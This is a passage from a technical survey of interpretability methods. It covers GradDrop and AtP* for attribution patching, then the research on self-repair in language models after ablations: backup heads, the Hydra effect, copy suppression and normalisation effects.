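This lower bound exceeds the plain score whenever $\alpha|D| > (2k+\alpha)|\hat C|$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 10$, the direct effect must be more than 21 times the plain score. A badly cancelled component will often meet that condition, and one that doesn't may still gain, because its actual score can be higher than the bound.

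The intuitive step can fail. Suppose two later layers each write back −0.95 times whatever they read from the component. An output of 1.00 shrinks to 0.05 after one layer and to 0.0025 after both. The direct path contributes 1.00, the path through each layer alone contributes −0.95, and the path through both contributes +0.9025. Dropping one layer doesn't uncover the direct effect, because the other still removes 95% of it. Both dropped scores are therefore 0.05, and $\alpha$ is about 0.1. In a 36-layer model, the GradDrop score is 0.005. If a single layer did all the cancelling and the plain score were the same, the GradDrop score would be 0.031.

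A milder version of this could be common, given the leaky neurons that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found. If thirty layers each removed 10% of what remained of a component's output, 4.2% of the output would be left, and dropping one of the thirty would raise that to 4.7%. GradDrop would hardly change the score, though shrinkage this uniform does little damage to the ranking.

### Opposing effects within one layer

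The formula also implies that GradDrop can't separate opposing effects that pass through two heads in the same layer, though no one has measured this failure. For example, a component in layer 1 of a five-layer model, at an earlier token position and so with no direct effect, might feed two heads in layer 3, with an effect of +1.00 through one and −0.95 through the other. Its plain score is 0.05. Dropping layer 3 removes the effects through both heads and gives zero, while dropping layer 2, 4 or 5 leaves the score at 0.05. The GradDrop score is therefore 0.15 divided by 4, or 0.0375, which is lower than the plain score.

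If the negative head were in layer 4 instead, with no path through both heads, dropping layer 3 would leave −0.95 and dropping layer 4 would leave 1.00, giving a GradDrop score of 0.51. So whether GradDrop detects the cancellation can depend entirely on whether the two heads share a layer.

The same thing happens with a head and an MLP neuron in the same layer, because GradDrop removes everything the layer adds to the residual stream. It does this at all token positions at once, so opposing effects through the layer at different positions are also removed together.

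Dropping one head's gradient at a time would separate the two heads, but it would take 144 backward passes in GPT-2 Small instead of twelve. It would also worsen the dilution if the researcher still averaged the results, because one informative score would be mixed with more than a hundred uninformative ones.

### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues combined GradDrop with a fix for saturated attention and called the result AtP\*. The fix recomputes the attention weights exactly after a change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. They tested AtP\* on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, measuring effects on the log-probability of the correct next token. The components were MLP neurons in some experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in others, with a separate component for each token position.

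The experiments used three single prompt pairs: the one about Barcelona and Beijing, a name-completion pair, and a pair of unrelated snippets of ordinary text. They also used a set of 120 name-completion pairs and a set of 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an".

Their main measure is the cost of verified recall, which is the total number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then verify components in ranked order until the $K$ with the largest true effects have been found. A perfect ranking would take $K$ passes. This measure is very sensitive to false negatives. If 99 of the top 100 components rank within the first 150 but the last one ranks 20,000th, finding all 100 takes about 20,000 passes.

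Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, such as patching components in random order or in groups. AtP\* was even better at finding all the important components on the single prompt pairs. The tests on neurons are the most informative about GradDrop, because the attention fix applies only to queries and keys. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, GradDrop ranked the largest neuron false negatives much higher. Kramár and colleagues report that GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives or left it the same across their experiments.

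However, GradDrop helps with only a few components. When Kramár and colleagues required only 90% of the important components instead of all of them, they found that the ones AtP\* still missed were a small minority. GradDrop is therefore easier to omit for someone who wants a rough picture of which components matter than for someone who needs a complete list.

The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated snippets, so their success doesn't seem to depend on a carefully matched pair of prompts. The direction of patching may matter more. On the name-completion set, AtP\* performed notably worse when the researchers copied clean activations into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation. All the models came from one family, and exhaustive patching took too much compute to run on more than a handful of prompt sets, so the results may not hold in other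 settings.

### Cost and recommended use

GradDrop needs $L$ more backward passes than plain attribution patching, but reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$. A backward pass starts at the output and is identical to an ordinary one until it reaches the dropped layer, so only the part from that layer down to the first has to be redone. This part ranges from almost nothing for layer 1 to nearly the whole pass for layer 36, and averages about half a pass.

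For a 36-layer model this comes to 18.5 backward passes. If each takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is roughly equivalent to 37 real patches, or 72 without the reuse. That adds little to a verification run of several thousand patches, but for a researcher who wants only the top ten components, it could easily be the largest part of the compute. GradDrop saves compute overall when it moves the last important component up the list by more places than the number of patches that could be run with the same compute. AtP\* can therefore look worse than the attention fix alone on a summary measure that gives similar weight to short and long lists.

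GradDrop needs its extra backward passes for every pair in a set of prompts, so running it on all 120 name-completion pairs in Pythia-12B takes 4,320 backward passes without the reuse, compared with 120 for the plain score. It also helps less on a set than on a single pair, because averaging the scores already removes much of the effect of cancellation. Suppose a component scores 0.01 on one pair in ten because of cancellation and 0.10 on the other nine. Its average is 0.091, so it would rank about where it should without any correction.

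Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend different versions for different settings:

| Setting | Recommended score |
|---|---|
| Single prompt pair | AtP\*, including GradDrop |
| Many prompt pairs, attention components | Attention fix without GradDrop |
| Many prompt pairs, neurons | Plain attribution patching |

They limit this advice to settings like the ones they tested, with small components and a metric based on the next token. For whole layers, where a gradient is less reliable, they suggest ordinary patching if there is enough compute for it. Another reason they leave GradDrop out when scoring connections is that it multiplies the compute for the most demanding step, comparing every pair of components, by up to $(L+1)/2$.

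GradDrop may also help with components whose ablation later layers compensate for. Kramár and colleagues point out that dropping the compensating layer's gradient gives a score without the compensation, so the average partly reflects the component's direct effect. But this only affects the initial ranking. If the researcher then verifies the component with a real patch, the later layer compensates again and the measured effect is small.

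### Later uses and tests

Few later studies have used GradDrop. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which predicts the effect of replacing experts in a mixture-of-experts model, uses attribution patching as a baseline without either part of AtP\*. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes an algorithm called "atp-gd", presumably attribution patching with GradDrop. The toolkit lists it as a research algorithm rather than a stable one.

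Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works at a different granularity. They also group it with corrections that use only the local curvature at the patched component. That description fits the attention fix but not GradDrop, which changes how the later layers respond. GradDrop still uses the same clean-run slopes as the plain score, so it recombines the path estimates without making any of them more accurate. Improving them requires something like the second-order correction that Zhang and Wang propose.

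Zhang and colleagues tested AtP\* on MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 30 prompts for each of three tasks. They used the scores to choose 256 neurons per layer to patch directly and kept the gradient estimates for the rest. They then measured the remaining error as a share of the summed true effects.

| Task | Error, plain ranking | Error, AtP\* ranking | Seconds per layer, plain | Seconds per layer, AtP\* |
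|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

AtP\* reduced the error by 0.2% to 1.2% of its original size and took between a third longer and twice as long. These small gains may not all come from GradDrop. Zhang and colleagues gave the plain ranking a fixed running time instead of exactly 256 patches. On a larger set of prompts, this left it with slightly fewer patches. That shortfall alone accounted for about 1% of its error on the agreement task, close to AtP\*'s whole gain on that task.

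We would expect these results from the formula in a deep model. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so when one later layer does the cancelling, the boost is at most about 1/41 of the direct effect. But average error is a poor measure of whether GradDrop rescues false negatives, which is its purpose. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so rescuing one or two would barely change the average. There may also have been few false negatives to rescue, since the plain ranking already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on these tasks. A fairer test would start from neurons with large true effects and low plain scores, and count how many GradDrop ranks high enough to fall within the verification budget.

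## Evidence that models compensate after an ablation

In 2022, researchers first described compensation for a real ablation in GPT-2 Small. They have since measured it in models roughly a hundred times larger, where it is common but far less regular than the early results suggested.

### What counts as self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own direct effect:

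$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

They subtract the clean value from the ablated one. In the signs used here, the first change is $-C$ and the second is $-D$, where $C$ is the total effect and $D$ the direct effect, so

$$\text{self-repair} = D - C.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes later in the model restore the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement has a direct effect close to zero, so $D$ is nearly the same as the head's direct effect on the clean run.

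Self-repair is the indirect effect with its sign reversed. It is a net figure, so if one later component restores 0.5 and another loses 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. It also includes any change in the final normalisation, because the direct effect is measured with the normalisation fixed at its clean scale.

| Case | Direct effect | Total effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
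| Partial self-repair | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Complete self-repair | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overcompensation | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Downstream breakage | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Partial self-repair of a harmful head | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

In overcompensation, the later changes restore more than the ablation removed, and the model does better without the head. In downstream breakage, later components depended on the head's output and do worse without it. Breakage makes the self-repair value negative, but so does compensation for the loss of a head that was suppressing the correct token. The sign of self-repair is therefore hard to interpret without the sign of the head's direct effect.

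An experiment that reports only accuracy cannot distinguish self-repair from redundancy, in which the remaining components are enough to produce the right answer without changing their outputs. Suppose five heads each add 0.5 to the correct token's logit, which exceeds the next-highest logit by 2.5. Ablating one head reduces this lead to 2.0. The model still gives the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't change, but no later component has responded and the self-repair is zero.

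### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first detailed case came from the name-completion task, called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 Small's computation backwards from the logits. At the end of the computation, they found three attention heads that attend to the name occurring only once and copy it to the output, which they called name mover heads. Two are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10, counting from zero.

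Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56 on intact runs. They ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. This preserved the information that a name should come next but not which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

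When they repeated their search on the ablated model, the largest positive direct effects came from heads that had contributed little before the ablation. They chose eight of these, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name mover heads. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Some heads that normally lower the correct name's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

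The 5% figure is not enough to calculate how much self-repair took place, because that also depends on the three heads' direct effects. The evidence for compensation is that other heads changed their outputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this change in its own version of the experiment. The logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads' response also grew as more name movers were removed, while the contributions of comparison heads stayed flat.

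Gong and colleagues then tested whether the backup heads were responsible for the small loss. They removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their clean outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. So the backup heads' response does reduce the loss. However, their direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice that amount. Presumably other parts of the model responded when the backup heads were held fixed.

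The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the clean run, before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text these heads sometimes move names even without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on one task and may not describe its role in the model.

### Whole layers in a 7B model

Wang and colleagues asked whether the effect occurred outside GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays (baseball).

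For each prompt, they recorded how much every attention and MLP layer added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token. They then replaced the output of one whole layer at the final position with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, let the rest of the model run, and recorded the direct effects again. The compensation for ablating layer $m$ is the sum of the changes in all later layers:

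$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l \text{ after } m} \left(\text{DE}^{\,l}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}^{\,l}_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

This is the same quantity as self-repair, except that it leaves out the final normalisation.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution substantially while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Several later MLP layers also pushed the preferred token down less than before.

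For each attention layer, a linear fit across all the prompts related the layer's direct effect to the compensation for its loss. At layer 23, the fit accounted for 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the compensation was rather than how much it restored. The slope gives the amount restored, and it was below one at every layer past the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly added 1.0 would have a total effect of only about 0.3.

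The 92% is also weaker evidence for the Hydra effect than it looks. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers reducing their opposing effect, and very little came from another attention layer compensating. Attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was ablated.

The relationship held only in the middle of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little for later layers to restore at the output. The last layers had few layers after them that could respond.

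### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the compensation they saw. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each training step. A network trained this way performs better if it doesn't depend on any particular part, so it might well learn backup components.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout or the related techniques that skip whole layers at random, yet the model compensated strongly after ablations. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still make self-repair stronger. Testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout, which neither group did.

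Dropout might instead reduce a related behaviour, in which consecutive layers oppose each other. Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in two model families, GPT-2 and Phi, and suggest that this may be because both have dropout built into their layers. This is weak evidence, because there are only two such families and they also differ from the others in many other respects.

If dropout isn't the cause, it is unclear why models self-repair. No one removes a model's layers in ordinary use, so robustness to ablation looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would create a "natural dropout" and favor models that can compensate for the loss. They did not test this. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many layers correct whatever error remains in the model's current prediction, in which case self-repair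 would be a by-product.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both earlier studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated one attention head at a time on The Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and GPT-2 Small and Medium, and fewer for other models, including Llama-7B.

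Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so when Rushing and Nanda compared models, they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. These averages don't describe self-repair on a typical token.

Many heads in the later layers of every model family tested showed self-repair. It appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where the attention and MLP layers run in parallel and only the final normalisation comes afterwards. Some self-repair can therefore happen without any other head or neuron responding to the ablation.

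The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct logit by a small but noticeable amount. The amount of repair also varied enormously from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads in Pythia-410M over 5,000 tokens. Two heads showed self-repair on average, but on many tokens later changes restored far less or far more than the head's direct effect. For the other two, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. One of these had large direct effects, which suggests that later changes restored nearly all of its contribution.

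Rushing and Nanda's results are quite different from the neat linear relationship at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. They expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results, but they did not. They conclude that a rule such as "later layers repair 70% of every late head" is false, and that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree on the last point. Based on experiments that gradually weaken a component, they argue that the opposing influence is already present before any ablation.

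The unevenness also makes it hard to express self-repair as one percentage for a whole model. When a head's direct effect on a token is close to zero, dividing the self-repair by it gives a very large number, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. To get usable percentages, Rushing and Nanda had to discard most tokens and cap the percentages for the rest between 0% and 100%, and they treat the results only as a rough guide.

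### Larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models repaired less on the name-completion task, even though larger models have more components that could act as backups. They compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name, strongest first, until they had removed a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits. They then measured the total effect on 2,000 new prompts.

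They also repeated the ablation while holding the main responding heads at their clean outputs. These were the heads whose contributions had risen most on a separate set of prompts, plus two in each model that normally suppress the predicted name.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Total effect | Share restored | Total effect with responding heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
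| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than the ablation removed, while the three larger ones restored less than half of what was removed. On another set of prompts, where the ablation removed a direct effect of 0.5, the smallest model restored about 0.55 and the largest about 0.12.

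The last column shows that the responding heads do protect the answer at every size. In the three largest models, holding them made the total effect larger than the direct effect that the ablation had removed. At 2.8B it was twice as large. Without the protective response, other later components evidently did a good deal worse, so the 46% in the table is the net result of strong repair and strong breakage. (At 1.4B, holding the heads also reduced the direct effect removed to 0.71, so that row is not quite comparable with the others.)

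This doesn't establish a general rule about model size, because it concerns one task and the change is more of a step between 1.4B and 2.8B than a steady decline. The 7B Chinchilla model restored about 70% on factual prompts, more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B restored here. The two experiments differ in the model, the task and the size of the ablated part, any of which could matter more than the number of parameters.

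Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models smaller. When they rounded ten heads of Pythia-410M in a deliberately crude way, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the damage that reached the output again generally rose with model size, from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest.

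A model can also compensate for an ablation and still lose the behaviour. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) ablated the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that were fetching information from the context at a given moment and counted the other heads that began to do so. After five or more heads were removed, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 heads that retrieve most often in general had begun retrieving. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were removed. The study counted changes in what heads do and did not measure logits, so we can't say what fraction of the lost effect the new heads restored.

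Some evidence suggests that induction heads have backups too. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Rushing and Nanda had informally observed that these heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Gong and colleagues searched eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families, for induction heads that became more important once the main ones were removed. In all eight models, adding these heads to an incomplete account of the induction circuit improved it more than adding random heads did. But in three of the eight, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well. The test measured how well a set of heads completes a circuit, not $D - C$ for individual heads, so it doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's observation.

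### Repair that the logits do not show

Wang, McGrath, Rushing and their co-authors all identified compensation by measuring direct effects on the logits. This method detects compensation for a component that writes the answer, but it misses the repair of information that only later components use.

Suppose a head at an early token position passes later heads the information that a name has occurred twice. Its direct effect on the next token is zero. If another head supplies the same information after the first is ablated, the output doesn't change, so the total effect is also zero. The formula then gives a self-repair of $0 - 0 = 0$, even though the second head has fully replaced the first. If the second head supplied only part of the information and the logit fell by 0.3, the formula would give −0.3, as if nothing had compensated for the ablation. For a component with no direct effect,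 self-repair can be positive only if the ablation raises the logit.

Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the Hydra effect also replaces missing features, meaning the intermediate information that an ablated layer would have passed on. The large total effects they found in early layers are consistent with either no repair there or a lot of repair that fell short. Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because those studies relied on logits. Reading a component's output through the unembedding becomes less reliable the further the component is from the end of the model.

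Even in late layers, direct effects can be misleading about which heads compensate. In Pythia-12B, Gupta and colleagues found that after the ablation, the direct contributions of the remaining heads, excluding the two suppressing ones, rose by a total of just 0.07 logits. Yet holding 34 of those heads at their clean outputs increased the damage by 0.30. Some of their changes may have cancelled in the sum, and some may have helped through other components.

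Patrawala and colleagues looked at the residual stream instead. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output rather than against it. This happened most strongly in the early layers, where direct effects on the logits are least informative. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment measured the direction of the response, not how much of the missing information came back. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

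### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models also cope with damaged input, often answering a question correctly when some of its words are missing or misspelt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences. They also trained two small attention-only models on uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted 10% to 90% of the positions.

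To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. In the first layer of the larger of the two small models, copying at the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as copying at the intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer the intact positions mattered more, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position that makes the prediction. The language models showed the same general shift. The influence of the corrupted words thus moves into the representations of the surrounding text in the early layers, and later layers collect it at the output.

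Recovery from a misspelt word differs from recovery after an ablation. A misspelling leaves every component of the model working, and the rest of the text may contain enough information to work out the answer, whereas ablating a head removes part of the model and leaves the text intact. Real text is also full of typos, so training encourages a language model to handle them, but ordinary training never includes an ablated head. The measurements differ too. Garg and Beck mostly count a recovery when the model still gives the correct answer. A missing word has no direct effect on the logits to compare with the total, so $D - C$ has no counterpart. They describe the two kinds of recovery as related but distinct, and a model's tolerance of typos is not evidence that its ablation scores are too low.

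Garg and Beck ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer of a small model while it processed corrupted sequences. On average across layers, accuracy hardly changed. They take this to mean that recovery does not depend on any particular group of heads in one layer. However, later layers may also have compensated for the missing heads, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

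Their small models recovered from corruption even though they had trained only on clean sequences. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, accuracy did not fall to 50% until 90% of positions were corrupted, compared with 40% before. Dropout might likewise strengthen recovery from ablations without being necessary for it.

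## What does the compensating

A head can show 0.3 logits of self-repair for several unrelated reasons. A later component that counteracted the head may have less to counteract once the head is gone. Another head may perform its function instead. The model's normalisation steps may enlarge whatever is left, without any later head or neuron responding. Researchers have some evidence for each, but their contributions vary a lot with the model, the task and the kind of ablation.

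### Opposition that eases

Suppose component P adds $x$ to the correct token's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts $0.7x$. Zero-ablating P removes its $x$ but also removes N's $-0.7x$, which depends on P's output, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The direct effect of P is $x$, its total effect is $0.3x$, and the self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda, who give this example, call N's subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure". No component takes over P's role, and N doesn't need to detect that P is missing.

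The example depends on N responding to P. If some earlier component caused both contributions independently, ablating P would leave N subtracting $0.7x$, and the logit would fall by the full $x$. Detecting erasure therefore requires an ablation, so Oskin's counts of opposing contributions in intact models can't measure it.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The clearest case of erasure is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, meaning head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced most of what this head does on ordinary web text to a single behaviour with three steps:

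1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the context. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head an input that strongly predicts one token, the head matched it most closely with an earlier occurrence of that token for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85%, the token the head attends to was among the ten whose logits it lowers most. They then deleted everything the head does except lower the logits of context tokens that the model is strongly predicting, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

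This behaviour leads to self-repair on the name-completion task. The name mover heads predict the correct name, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then suppress it, though not enough to change the answer. If a researcher ablates the name movers, these two heads have much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing what the two heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about other people. The suppressing heads then attended almost equally to both names in the prompt.

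They also measured how much of the self-repair came from these two heads. If a component adds $x_c$ to the logit difference on the clean run and $y_c$ after the ablation, its share is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over everything after the name movers. The two suppressing heads together had a share of 39%. Since the denominator is a net change, any later component that does worse after the ablation makes it smaller and inflates the other shares. The figure also describes one task in one small model.

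Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, the model predicts that token less strongly, which leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. Ablating head 10.7 therefore makes head 11.10 suppress more. The path through head 11.10 accounted for up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium, and a weaker form in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. In a separately trained copy of GPT-2 Small, one head also opposed the correct name less after the ablation, but it had attended equally to both names beforehand, so its mechanism must differ somewhat.

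They don't know why models learn to do this. One possibility is that it prevents overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another is that it corrects a crude tendency to repeat words from the context. Either way, the head is useful on ordinary text, and the self-repair would be a side effect.

### Erasing layers and neurons

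MLP layers can play the same role. In the Hydra experiments, several later MLP layers had a weaker opposing effect after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues noticed that the pattern across MLP layers kept its shape and mostly shrank. They suggest that these layers clear out information the model no longer needs, as a sort of memory management, though they describe their supporting examples as largely anecdotal.

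Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and took the 2% of tokens on which the final MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron in that layer whose direct effect had risen most. Usually this neuron's direct effect was negative in the clean run and less negative after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always helped the correct token.

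Most of the neurons picked for the largest rise started with a negative contribution. This is reasonable evidence for anti-erasure, because the same selection could have picked neurons that went from zero to a positive contribution, as a backup would.

A single neuron can do a surprising amount of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of them, the top repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In many cases, the gains of a few top neurons added up to nearly all of the layer's self-repair.

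However, other neurons changed too. Across the four models, the direct effects of roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts. The total size of these changes was substantial, but they largely cancelled out. The gains of the top neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative direct effect in the clean run, so the model's other repairing neurons may have been doing something other than opposing less.

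The responsible neurons also change from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten repairing neurons for each token in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among them for more than 16% of tokens. They suspect that different neurons erase different groups of related words. To prevent this repair on the name-completion task, a researcher could hold two heads at their clean values, but there is no similarly short list of neurons for general text.

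### Backups that take over

Backup heads respond to an ablation in the opposite way to suppressing heads, with the same result for the correct name. McDougall and colleagues worked out how both kinds of head react to the name movers in GPT-2 Small:

| Type of head | Response when the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
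| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

Ablating the name movers reverses the pattern in the middle column. The suppressing heads then attend to the name less and the backup heads attend to it more, and both changes raise the name's logit.

It is less obvious why a model would contain heads that can do a job but normally don't. Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation, in which each layer's input is a guess at the final output and the layer reduces the error in that guess. For example, an early component might write into the residual stream a signal that a name needs copying. The first suitable head to read the signal copies the name and probably also writes something that marks the task as done, so later heads with the same ability do little. Ablating the first head leaves the original signal in the stream, and a later head responds to it.

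A backup head would then do what it does on any prompt where the task is unfinished. This fits with GPT-2 Small's backup heads sometimes copying names even when nothing is ablated.

Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. If heads respond to a task being finished, a head that reads its own output should have a smaller direct effect. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium did shrink, and it fell further as they scaled the added output from one to five times its normal size. But other heads had a larger effect when they read their own output, and some showed a mix of increases and decreases, so the pattern does not hold for heads in general.

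The second experiment gave the backup heads in GPT-2 Small the residual stream that the name movers read. The backup heads began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that something in between normally turns the backup heads off. But the intervention amounts to zero-ablating every attention and MLP layer between the two groups, so it can't show which of those layers turns the backup heads off.

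There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda found that previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, and suggest that what these heads do may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for it. Gong and colleagues later found possible backups for induction heads, however. Some behaviour also depends on several heads working in sequence. On the name-completion task, certain heads have to pass the name movers information about which name to avoid, and a later layer can't easily redo that step in time.

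An experiment by McDougall and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that backup heads correct the model's current prediction of the next token. If they did, they should respond to how strongly the residual stream predicts the name. But when the researchers removed the name-predicting part of the name movers' output from the backup heads' input, most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of the name movers' output must be suppressing them. It could be a marker that the task is finished, but no one has identified it.

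### Repair by the final normalisation

The direct effect holds the scale factor of the final normalisation (LayerNorm in many models) at its clean value. A real ablation changes this factor, which grows with the length of the residual stream vector, and this change alone can restore part of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda derived how much for the simplest case, a head with nothing after it except the normalisation. Let $r$ be the final stream on the clean run, $S$ its scale factor and $w$ the vector that reads off the correct token's logit $\ell$. The ablation replaces the head's output $h$ with $h'$, and the scale factor becomes $S'$. The clean logit and the direct effect are

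$$\ell = \frac{r\cdot w}{S}, \qquad D = \frac{(h-h')\cdot w}{S}.$$

After the ablation the stream is $r-(h-h')$, so the new logit is

$$\ell' = \frac{\big(r-(h-h')\big)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\ell - D).$$

The total effect is the difference between the two logits:

$$C = \ell - \ell' = \frac{S}{S'}\,D - \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.51 and the second is 0.20, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the direct effect.

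Subtracting $C$ from $D$ gives the self-repair, which is

$$D - C = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(\ell - D).$$

The repair therefore depends mainly on the size of the remaining logit, and hardly at all on what the head contributed. If the head's direct effect were only 0.1, the same ratio would restore 0.198, so the logit would rise after the ablation.

Rescaling also raises the logits of other tokens, so its effect depends on the metric. Suppose the main rival has a logit of 8 and the head contributes nothing to it. The correct token's lead falls from 2 on the clean run to $1.02 \times 1.5 = 1.53$ after the ablation. This is a drop of 0.47, so the normalisation has restored only 0.03 of the 0.5 that the ablation removed. Unless the rival's logit is low, this kind of repair will be much smaller when measured by the logit difference than by the correct token's logit.

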